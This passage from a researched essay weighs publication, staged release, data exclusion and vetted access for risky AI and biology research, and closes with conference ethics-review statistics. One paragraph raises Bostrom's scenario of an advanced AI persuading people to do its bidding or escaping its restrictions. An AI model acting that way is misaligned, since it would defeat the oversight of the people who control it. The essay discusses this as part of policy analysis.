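Bostrom's most serious concern about openness is that it would narrow the gap between competing developers. Suppose a company has built a very powerful system but needs six more months to make it safe. With a year's lead, it can wait and still be ahead. If rivals have read its research and are only weeks behind, waiting means losing the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. A company in a close race may also reject safety measures that make its system slower, even if it could accept them with a larger lead.

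He expects openness to have only a modest effect on the overall speed of progress. More people could use each discovery, and laboratories would duplicate less work, but companies might invest less if rivals could copy their results. Google's experience with the transformer fits his concern that openness makes competition closer.

Secrecy has not eased the race between AI companies either. Leading companies have published less about their best models since 2022, yet Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, the digital-rights group EFF warned that less publication could lead to an arms race between corporate giants. The present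 situation resembles that warning, but commercial competition could explain both the secrecy and the race.

Emma Pierson thinks open and secret research can both speed up the development of dangerous models, and her view fits this history better than a simple preference for openness or secrecy. Even unpublished discoveries may reach rivals when employees change jobs. Bostrom similarly argues in *Information Hazards* that if a country can keep its weapons technology secret for only about one generation, inventing new generations faster may not increase its lead and may bring everyone to more destructive weapons sooner.

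If Pierson is right, decisions about publication come too late to remove much of the risk. A company worried about the pace of progress would have to decide whether to do the research at all. Pierson is willing to wait longer for medical advances from AI if slower deployment gives society time to prepare. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risks at the start of a project, as medical researchers do before they experiment on people, but they recognise this is hard for general methods with many possible uses.

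Bostrom's conclusions also depend on the kind of information. He generally favours openness about a developer's goals and governance, and about safety methods as long as they do not reveal too much else. He is less certain about publishing what systems can do, because it helps governments prepare but may intensify competition. For scientific methods and code, he considers sharing them early and stopping later, when AI becomes more dangerous. But rivals have little reason to trust a developer's promise to share if the developer can withdraw it at the decisive moment.

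### Harm without an attacker

Shevlane and Dafoe designed their framework to analyze deliberate misuse. They suggest extending it to accidents by replacing attackers with careless users. Defenders can then repair the technology itself as well as protect the people around it. For example, if a text generator sometimes produces racist abuse, its developers can delay publication until they have fixed the problem.

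The extension works less well if a system causes harm by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* includes the possibility that a very advanced AI could persuade people to do its bidding or escape the restrictions on it. Even a careful user could then be in danger. In the worked example, "attempts" would no longer count the people trying to cause harm, and *f* would have to be the share of developers who had corrected the flaw. Publishing a description of the flaw might help all developers, but it could also help someone trying to reproduce it.

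The pace of progress is even harder to include in this comparison. A paper that halves the cost of training a model might be useless to criminals and reveal no vulnerability to patch. But if hundreds of well-meaning laboratories used it to build more powerful systems, society would have less time to prepare for them. An assessment that considered only misuse would miss this kind of risk, which Bostrom calls a development hazard. Shevlane and Dafoe explicitly leave out the wider consequences of a technology's spread, such as unemployment and military instability.

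Disclosure can still help with dangers that come from the system itself. Bostrom suggests that developers can more easily fool themselves about a model's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Outside researchers may notice risks the developer has overlooked, and may care more about safety because they have less to gain commercially from a more capable model. They need enough access to study the model, but the developer does not have to give the public the same access.

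## What lies between full publication and secrecy?

A developer that considers full publication too risky can leave something out, wait, or choose who gets access. Whittlestone and Ovadya describe these as choices about content, timing and distribution. They add that most researchers hold something back even when nobody is worried about misuse, often for practical or commercial reasons.

### Delay

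The mildest restriction is to publish everything after a delay. This gives defenders time to prepare, as when a software vendor patches a bug before the details are published. The researchers or their employer usually choose the date, although a journal can also hold a paper back.

A short delay in publishing does little harm to other scientists, but the discoverers risk losing credit to a rival who publishes first. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues propose that AI laboratories store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. The time stamp would presumably let researchers prove later that they had the result first.

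Delaying publication helps only if someone uses the extra time to build a defence. A company that withholds a result without telling the people who could build one only postpones the harm.

### Staged release and GPT-2

In a staged release, a developer publishes weaker versions of a model first and watches for misuse before publishing stronger ones. The best-known case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, though it often needed a few attempts and sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

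OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains why the company held back the full GPT-2 model. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

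| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and the code for generating text, but no training code or dataset |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs and part of the training text for everyone; the two larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a template legal agreement for sharing models |
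| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

Many machine-learning researchers disliked the plan. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they suspected OpenAI of creating hype and complained that they could not replicate or verify the work. People in AI policy mostly favoured the plan, though they did not consider this model especially dangerous. EFF left open whether withholding the model was correct but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, one supporter argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse their models.

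The secrecy made the work harder to check. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, tried to rebuild the full model and found very little in OpenAI's paper about how the company had cleaned the data. They contacted OpenAI's researchers several times about the model and its evaluation, without success.

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how students with no previous experience in language modelling replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 by adapting the code of the fake-news model Grover. Training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model scored about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. They released the weights while OpenAI was still withholding its own, arguing that many others could also replicate GPT-2 and that such models help to detect machine-written text.

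By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and several organisations had chosen to hold back their own large models. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release a full-size copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He kept it private after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. His decision suggests that persuasion can work, but a release plan is fragile if it depends on persuading every student who can replicate the model.

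OpenAI used the time between stages to study the risks with four research institutions. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. When Cornell later asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions out of 10, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI became more willing to release the full model because the last increase was so small. The comparison was reasonable because the 774-million-parameter version was already public, but it also means that each stage of a release makes the next one easier to justify.

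Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August, the company had estimated that a useful detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts a website checked.

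In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. This doesn't show that staging prevented misuse, because the model may never have been very dangerous. That explanation is more likely because the students' full-size copy was public for part of that period. Other developers had also released larger models since August. OpenAI said it had completed the remaining stage partly to give the field a full test case.

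A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022, Stability AI put its image generator Stable Diffusion online and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the launch, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Leaving details out of a paper

Authors can publish their conclusions and leave out the instructions for repeating the work. The most famous attempt to do this involved H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed a large share of those known to have caught it. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's submitted its paper to *Nature*.

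In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the details needed to reproduce them. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see those details would get them separately, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, most of the experts favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

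The board examined revised versions of the papers in March and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. It had concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the information could help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* followed in June.

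The board could only advise, so the journals and authors had to decide how to respond, under considerable political pressure. Omitting the details would have prevented other laboratories from checking the experiments, and might have hidden the warning signs from people monitoring bird flu. It would also have come late, because Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers and officials had already read the manuscripts.

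American rules for dual-use biology research are again unsettled. In *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, Zhang (2026) reports that a 2024 policy would have strengthened oversight, but an executive order superseded it in 2025, and the government had not issued a replacement by 28 July 2026. Zhang proposes a national programme with eleven parts, introduced in three phases. Safeguards on publication come in the last phase, after oversight of laboratories and plans for emergencies. The evidence for such safeguards comes mainly from case studies and related fields, so even supporters of tighter controls have little proof that editing papers prevents harm.

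### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Biological models learn from genetic sequences, protein structures and other biological data, as language models learn from text. Unlike the flu researchers, developers of these models can leave data on dangerous viruses out of training, which should make the models worse at tasks involving those viruses. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and then released the weights.

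*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that excluding viral sequences from training data weakens a model's predictions about viruses. This weakness is in the weights, so it is present in every copy of the model, unlike a filter such as DeepSeek's.

Leaving viral data out of training makes a model less useful to researchers who want to study viruses or develop vaccines. It also protects only partially, because someone with the weights can train the model further on viral data and restore some of the missing ability. This takes skill, but much less than building the model from nothing. The method works best when the missing data is hard to obtain, but many viral sequences are already in public databases.

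More than 100 scientists have called for controls on biological data. One resulting proposal, the Biosecurity Data Levels, sorts datasets into five tiers, from 0 to 4, according to how much they could help a model learn dangerous abilities. Access rules become stricter with each tier. These rules could limit access to new experimental results, but not to data that people have already downloaded.

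### Reviewing a model before anyone trains it

Each developer currently decides whether to leave data out. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models that found safeguards against misuse in fewer than 1.5%. Many developers are academics with little money for safety testing and a strong incentive to publish quickly.

Hanke and colleagues therefore want a review to take place before training, while developers can still build safeguards in. A project would need one if it met either of two conditions:

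- The developers can reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous ability, such as predicting how a virus could evade immunity.
- They plan to train it on data from levels 1 to 4 of the Biosecurity Data Levels.

Reviewers would assess the model's risks and benefits separately, combine the results, and recommend precautions in proportion to the risk. They might ask the developers to leave out some data or to choose who can use the finished model. At a university, the lead researcher would flag the project and an institutional board would help with the review. Funders could also require a review before awarding a grant, and companies would use their own ethics boards. Participation would be voluntary at first and could become compulsory for models that might contribute to a pandemic.

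This is more practical for biology than for general-purpose AI because many biological models have a single purpose. EVEScape, for example, was designed to predict viral mutations that escape the immune system, so a reviewer could have judged the risk from the research plan. A broad model's abilities are much harder to foresee. The proposal also has no numerical scoring system yet, and relies on researchers to recognise and report that their own project may be dangerous. The condition about data partly addresses this, because checking a list of datasets takes less judgement than predicting abilities.

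Reviewers also have to decide what counts as dangerous. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, recommend judging a model by what it can do, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, rather than by whether it deals with a pathogen on an official list. Lists are easier to follow but soon go out of date. Pannu and colleagues would focus narrowly on abilities that could lead to pandemics and test for those before release. An early review cannot replace such tests, because a trained model may be more capable than its developers expected.

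### Giving details only to vetted readers

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, solved the practical problem that the H5N1 board could not solve. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested whether AI could help someone evade this screening. They used protein-design software to rewrite harmful proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but their structures stayed similar, and found that screening programs missed many of the rewritten versions.

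The team worked with screening companies and biosecurity organisations on a patch before publishing. The updated programs caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The team ran its tests on computers, so it had not shown that the proteins would do any harm. Hanke and colleagues report that redesigned proteins were not active enough in laboratory tests.

The published paper explains the weakness and the fix. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. It sorts the material by hazard, checks who is applying and why, and grants access accordingly. Microsoft, which employs Wittmann and Horvitz, gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this, so the arrangement should outlast the project.

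Under this system, other scientists can still verify the work, but they have to apply and wait. A mistaken refusal could block useful research, and an approved reader could leak the files. The main advantage over letting the authors decide is that IBBIS has no stake in whether a critic finds a mistake in the paper.

### Access through an interface only

A developer that offers access only through an API keeps the weights and can still act against misuse. Outside scientists cannot study the model's internals, and may be unable to repeat an experiment after the developer changes or retires the model. The developer usually makes all the decisions about access. The restriction fails if someone steals the weights or if users find ways around the filters.

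The most restricted releases of 2026 combined this with vetting. In April, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because its abilities had increased so much. Anthropic had judged the model strikingly good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and gave access only to its partners in Project Glasswing. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations.

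Anthropic still published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says this was the first time the company had published such an account without putting the model on sale. Outsiders could therefore read about the tests in detail but not repeat them. Anthropic said the model had already found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported restricting the model to security researchers in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

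OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, the same month. At first, only business customers in the United States could apply. The Decoder reports that applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and restrict the model to approved staff in a secure environment. The first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna and the non-profit Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) announced that eligible organisations worldwide could apply from 11 September.

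OpenAI was more open with GPT-2 than developers were with these models. It released larger and larger versions to everyone, and after nine months anyone could download the full weights. With GPT-Rosalind, it gave more customers access but kept the weights private. Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release of Mythos Preview when it introduced the model. The evidence of danger was also stronger in 2026. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were largely predictions, while Mythos Preview had already found real flaws that the software's owners could confirm.

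### Why weights need more caution than papers

Publication is irreversible, but a developer that withholds something can still publish it later. Wasil and colleagues argue that this asymmetry should count when the risks are very uncertain. Withholding also causes permanent losses, since nobody can recover the research others would have done in the meantime. The asymmetry matters more for weights than for a paper on training methods, because weights are useful even to people who could never have trained the model.

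Withholding a method also tends to protect it for less time, because someone else may discover it. How long the protection lasts depends largely on the cost of reproducing the work. Gokaslan and Cohen needed about $50,000 of computing to reproduce GPT-2. Five years after the model's release, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, did it in 24 hours for $672, about 74 times less (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). Training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and at the same rate of decline, a copy would cost roughly $1.3 million after five years. The rate may be different for larger models, but withholding the weights of an expensive model should delay a small group by years and a rich competitor by much less.

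The decision may also rest with whoever is least careful. Suppose ten laboratories have equally dangerous models and nine keep the weights private. If the tenth publishes, everyone has access to a dangerous model, and the other nine have only delayed this. Wasil and colleagues connect this problem to the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the least cautious member of a group to decide the outcome when each can act alone. This is another reason to set rules for the whole field.

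### Who gets access?

Restricting access can favour already powerful institutions. The named partners for Mythos Preview were mostly very large companies, and GPT-Rosalind's requirements are much easier for a drug company to meet than for a small university laboratory. A researcher in a poor country may have an excellent reason to use a model but no compliance department. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a note on an article in *TIME*, links the spread of such restrictions to the question of who should govern access. Companies have a commercial interest in governing it themselves, because they can favour good customers and present this as a safety measure.

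Several people have proposed taking the choice away from the developer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could decide who gets early access. This would bring in a wider range of testers, who could criticise the model without fear of losing access. Whittlestone and Ovadya argue that established procedures would make it harder for laboratories to cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. IBBIS already does something like this for one paper. A board for a commercial model would require the company to give up control over its own product, which would probably take a law or a contract.

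Another reply is to restrict fewer models. Hanke and colleagues say that most biological models pose no substantial risk, so a well-designed review would leave their developers alone. They also consider it fairer to tell researchers about the requirements at the start than to block them when they try to publish. Access can also widen over time. OpenAI expanded access to GPT-Rosalind in September, though still only to organisations that met its conditions.

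A neutral board would not help a laboratory that cannot afford the required security. Governments or charities could pay for secure facilities, with trained staff, that small institutions share. Researchers would have to show that their project was legitimate, but they would not need the resources of a large company to take part.

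## Can conferences and journals screen research for harm?

A conference or journal can apply the same rules to thousands of authors, while a developer decides only how to release its own model. NeurIPS began screening papers for possible harm in 2020. In the first two years, it received more than 18,000 submissions to its main programme and rejected five of them on ethical grounds. Its ethics reviewers persuaded other authors to change their papers, often by adding a discussion of the risks. Screening can catch careless treatment of data or people, but it is poorly suited to stopping a dangerous method from spreading.

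### What researchers wanted

Many AI researchers supported some form of review before the screening began. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading venue. They asked whether, before publishing work that might do harm, research institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of doing so. Of the respondents, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed. Those who knew more about AI safety were more likely to agree.

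In the same survey, 84% of respondents thought that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought the same about the trained model. Most wanted the field to encourage but not require researchers to share code, data and models. People in universities and companies gave similar answers.

These opinions date from September and October 2019, when OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. Only 17% of the 3,030 people the team contacted took part. The question was also about review inside companies, governments and universities. Someone who wants an employer to discuss risks may still object to a conference rejecting papers because of them.

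### The impact statement

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, covering both good and bad consequences for society. The organisers also warned that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. The forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* quotes their announcement.

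At NeurIPS 2020, the ordinary referees were supposed to judge only the technical contribution. If someone flagged a paper, a second group with expertise in both ethics and machine learning would have to approve it, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020). In practice, the organisers sent on only the 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. The programme chairs rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised them. Some authors had to explain the risks more clearly, and others had to remove a problematic dataset. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2020 Venue Overview* puts the total number of submissions at 9,467, so about one paper in 730 received an ethics review.

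The statement itself had little influence on decisions. Organisers asked referees to check whether it was adequate, but would not reject a paper solely because the statement was poor. In a survey for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), more than 75% of the researchers who had submitted a paper believed that referees ignored the statements, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how referees would judge the statements. Referees may have paid more attention than authors realised, but authors who expect nobody to use the statement have little reason to work hard on it.

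### The checklist and ethics review

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and social impact. It also began sending every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even those unlikely to be accepted. The organisers wanted to educate authors more than to police them. *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022) dates the power to reject a paper on ethical grounds alone to 2021, but the organisers had already announced it in 2020 and used it four times.

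*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that referees flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions for ethics review. Most of the flagged papers each went to two reviewers from a pool of 105. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made specific changes, and eventually published all eight. They rejected another because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. A separate track for datasets, which joined the process late, sent ten papers for ethics review and rejected one, partly on ethical grounds.

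The ethics reviewers often dealt with projects that had collected personal data without consent, apparently mistreated crowd workers, or used datasets their creators had withdrawn. Other papers described face recognition or programs that could generate convincing fake content. Some authors had devised attacks on systems already in public use without properly warning the owners. The reviewers frequently asked only for more discussion of the problem. In more serious cases, they asked for new experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could get the data and code.

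Referees flagged more papers in the following years, but many of the flags were mistaken. NeurIPS (2022) counted 500 flagged papers, at least 153 of which had no apparent ethical problem. The share in the table is based on the slightly lower total for 2022 in NeurIPS (2023).

| Conference | Papers sent or flagged for ethics review | Share of submissions | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 | 0.1% | 7 accepted conditionally, 4 rejected |
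| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 | 2.9% | 8 accepted conditionally, 1 rejected |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 500 (474 in the later count) | 4.4% | No apparent problem in at least 153 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 | 3.8% | Fewer flags on dataset papers than in 2022 |
| NAACL 2021, main track | 143 | 8% | 7 accepted conditionally |

### How reliable are the flags?

Ethics reviewers normally see a paper only if a referee or area chair flags it, and NeurIPS referees in 2021 were very inconsistent. Only one referee had raised the flag on 97% of the flagged papers. That year NeurIPS also gave 882 papers to two separate committees to test how consistent its decisions were. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882), so the referees were responding to something in the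 papers, but the second committee still missed 20 of the 23 that the first had flagged.

Ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Going by the percentages that Bengio and colleagues report, both reviewers found a problem in about 39% of papers with two ethics reviews, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed on the remaining 26%.

Many of the mistaken flags were for badly presented results or for plagiarism, which the review form wrongly listed as an example of an ethical issue. Such errors reduce the overlap between the papers that different committees flag, so referees might agree more often about a seriously dangerous paper.

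But referees also missed fairly obvious cases. Late in the process, the programme chairs searched the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for terms related to surveillance and generated faces or voices. They found unflagged papers that should have had an ethics review. Bengio and colleagues recommended running such searches routinely and training referees to recognise the problems.

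### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS still requires the checklist and rejects papers without one before review. Authors no longer need a separate section on broader impact, but they should still consider possible harm. The organisers tell referees to reward authors for being open about negative effects, and an unfavourable answer on the checklist is not usually a reason for rejection. This makes sense because authors would otherwise learn to hide the risks, but it also means that an author can admit to a serious risk and still have the paper accepted.

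The NeurIPS code of ethics sets firmer limits, prohibiting research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal and work that facilitates illegal activity. Authors who expose a security weakness should follow the system owner's procedure for reporting it. Authors can meet the rule on controlling access to high-risk models by making users accept a code of conduct, but this is a weak safeguard because someone planning a crime can accept the code and ignore it.

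NeurIPS can investigate a violation even after the conference, and may then revoke the paper's published status and inform the authors' employers. These penalties could damage an academic's career, but they cannot undo a release.

Ethics reviewers have little time. NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers to review up to five papers each, mainly from 6 to 20 July, which overlapped with ICML, and scheduled emergency reviews from 22 July to 13 August. Bengio and colleagues had found that ethics reviewers often needed to read a whole paper to judge whether its authors had dealt with a problem, because the references in the checklist were not enough.

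### Other conferences and journals

NAACL, a leading conference on language processing, used a similar system in 2021. Its referees sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers to the ethics committee (NAACL, 2021), whose chairs then removed papers that seemed to have been flagged by mistake. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) describes the conditions the conference set for seven papers. Most of the conditions concerned research on human subjects, such as whether an institutional board had approved the study. The larger ACL conference that year accepted 28 papers conditionally through its ethics committee, which rejected none.

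ACL's conferences now share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review (ARR). Referees who flag a paper for ethics review have to give a reason, and the ethics chairs make an initial assessment before assigning a full review. The *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* warns referees that flagging too many papers burdens the system and may delay valuable research. Requiring a reason probably prevents some careless flags, but it may also discourage a referee who has a vague worry about a subject outside their field.

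Journals can take more time than conferences to assess a dangerous paper. *Nature* and *Science* held the bird flu papers for months while biosecurity specialists considered the risks, and a conference with a fixed date could not have waited that long. NeurIPS also relies on volunteers who cover issues from copyright to surveillance. But the specialists advising the journals reversed their recommendation, so the decision was still hard with more time and expertise.

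### What disclosure rules achieve

A rule on disclosure is easier to enforce than a judgement about harm, because an editor can see whether a paper includes a link to its code. Disclosure can also prevent harm by letting outsiders find faults. In medicine, for example, a model may work well on the patients in the original study but badly on those at another hospital. Other researchers can check this much more easily if they have the model.

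In *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 268 studies that five leading radiology journals published in 2022. They counted a model as available if the paper supplied what another team would need to run it on new data. By that definition, 39.9% of the studies made their models available. The rate was 73.3% for traditional regression models and 11.5% for deep-learning models. Researchers can often share a regression model by printing a short formula, while sharing a deep-learning model requires a file of weights and usually a program to run it.

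One of the journals, *Radiology*, required authors to share code. Of its 21 deep-learning studies, 14 shared code, but only two supplied a usable model. At the other four journals, 11 of 92 studies supplied one, so the code requirement does not seem to have made models more available. Lee and colleagues credit the requirement with the high rate of code sharing. This is plausible, but the sample is small and they did not compare the journal's papers from before and after the requirement.

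None of the five journals required authors to share weights. A stricter rule might help, but Lee and colleagues warn that developers with commercial interests could post preprints instead. Privacy and medical-device rules can also limit what authors may release. The team suggests that authors who cannot share a model could offer an online demonstration or explain why.

Another recent rule requires authors to say whether they used AI tools in their work. Zhan and Moore (2026), in *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, tested whether authors who declare AI use also tend to share data and code. They analysed 10,000 papers on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, and found only a weak link. The odds of declaring AI use were 1.36 times as high for papers that shared data, and 1.11 times as high for papers that shared code. If half of the papers without shared data had an AI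 declaration, about 58% of those with shared data would have one. The equivalent figure for code would be about 53%. Readers can therefore infer very little from an AI declaration about whether they will be able to check the results.

Only 216 of the 10,000 papers named a tool and gave its purpose. Those papers were more likely to share code but less likely to share data, which does not fit the idea that some authors are more open about everything. The measurements are also uncertain. Zhan and Moore report that more than half of the papers declared some use of AI, but their more detailed classification found a declaration in only about 30%. They had not checked that classification against papers labelled by people.

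Coakley and colleagues tested checklists more broadly. They compared how fast reporting of each of seven items of documentation improved before and after each of the five conferences introduced its checklist or guideline. Improvement was faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

This test may underestimate the effect of checklists. Papers with open datasets were already so common that their share could not keep rising quickly, and some conferences had only two or three years of data after the change. The clearest exception was the share of NeurIPS papers describing their hardware, which grew by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and 11.7 points a year after it. Hardware is one of the easiest items to add because authors can describe it in a sentence.

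Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They applied success rates from an earlier study of only 22 papers to the numbers of papers that shared code and data, and did not rerun the experiments themselves. The rise is therefore more credible than the exact figures.

Together, these studies suggest that authors tend to supply what a journal or conference specifically requests, particularly when that is easy to do, but do not become more open in other ways. A conference that requires a paragraph on possible misuse will probably get one, but if it also wants authors to withhold a dangerous file or warn the owner of a vulnerable system, it needs to require that directly.

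### Screening comes late

NeurIPS accepts papers that are already public as preprints, so anyone may be able to read a paper before an ethics reviewer does. Rejecting a paper leaves its preprint online, along with any released weights, as would have happened with DeepSeek-R1. A conference could refuse to consider such papers, but many researchers would probably submit elsewhere.

Companies can also avoid strict venues more easily than academics can. Strict screening therefore has the most effect on people who depend on conferences, who may not have the most dangerous models.

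Even a willing author may not get a well-informed review. In 2021, 92 of NeurIPS's 105 ethics reviewers had expertise in discrimination, bias or fairness, compared with 34 in privacy and security. None of the seven categories of expertise was specifically about biological or chemical weapons. This mix of expertise suited the problems that usually came up, but a paper on designing viruses would have needed a reviewer who knew what a skilled attacker could already do.

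Referees also seldom have the access they need to test a model. Judging whether a model would help an attacker requires trying it on realistic tasks and comparing the results with what the attacker could do without it. Khang, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* that referees in that field often accept results tested on a single dataset. Referees cannot judge how dangerous a method is if they cannot tell whether it works.

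### Too many papers, and inconsistent decisions

The number of submissions is growing faster than the supply of good referees. A June 2026 statistics blog post by Jessica, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, cites reports that the latest ACL submission cycle received more than 17,000 papers, up from about 10,000 in the previous one. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days. It now receives that many every 19 days and has announced a limit on submissions per author.

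Ethics review adds to this work. At NAACL's 2021 flagging rate of 8%, a cycle of 17,000 papers would produce 1,360 flagged papers, before the chairs removed any flagged by mistake. With two ethics reviewers for each flagged paper and five papers per reviewer, the organisers would need 544 ethics reviewers. They could lower that number by asking referees to flag fewer papers, but they would then miss more real problems.

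Reviewers also reach inconsistent decisions about scientific quality, which is what they are trained to judge. In a 2014 NeurIPS experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 166 papers, and their lists of accepted papers overlapped by only 43%, according to *How Objective is Peer Review?* (2020).

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger experiment of 2021, which also exposed the inconsistent ethics flags. The two committees reached different decisions on 23% of the papers. Because most submissions are rejected, the committees could agree on many papers simply by both rejecting them. If each committee accepts 24 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 23, each accepts 11 or 12 papers that the other rejects, or about half of its list. Committees accepting 24 at random would disagree on about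 36. Beygelzimer and colleagues similarly estimate that about half of the accepted papers would change if NeurIPS repeated its review. The result was consistent with that of 2014, so the process had apparently not become much more arbitrary as the conference grew.

Inconsistent screening gives authors extra chances to publish a harmful paper. If each conference independently had a 50% chance of stopping the paper (an invented figure), an author who tried up to three conferences would have an 87.5% chance of publishing it. Conferences could reduce that chance by telling one another which papers they reject on ethical grounds, as NeurIPS already tells other conferences when it catches authors colluding with referees. But a mistaken rejection would then count against the paper at other conferences too.

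AI might help with some of this. Wilder, a NeurIPS area chair, writes in *What's next for machine learning peer review?* that most of the reviews he sees do not help him much in deciding whether to accept a paper, and that AI clearly wrote much of the text in some of them. He thinks current models can still check proofs, code and experimental practice better than the average referee, but this is one area chair's judgement, and he wants it formally tested.

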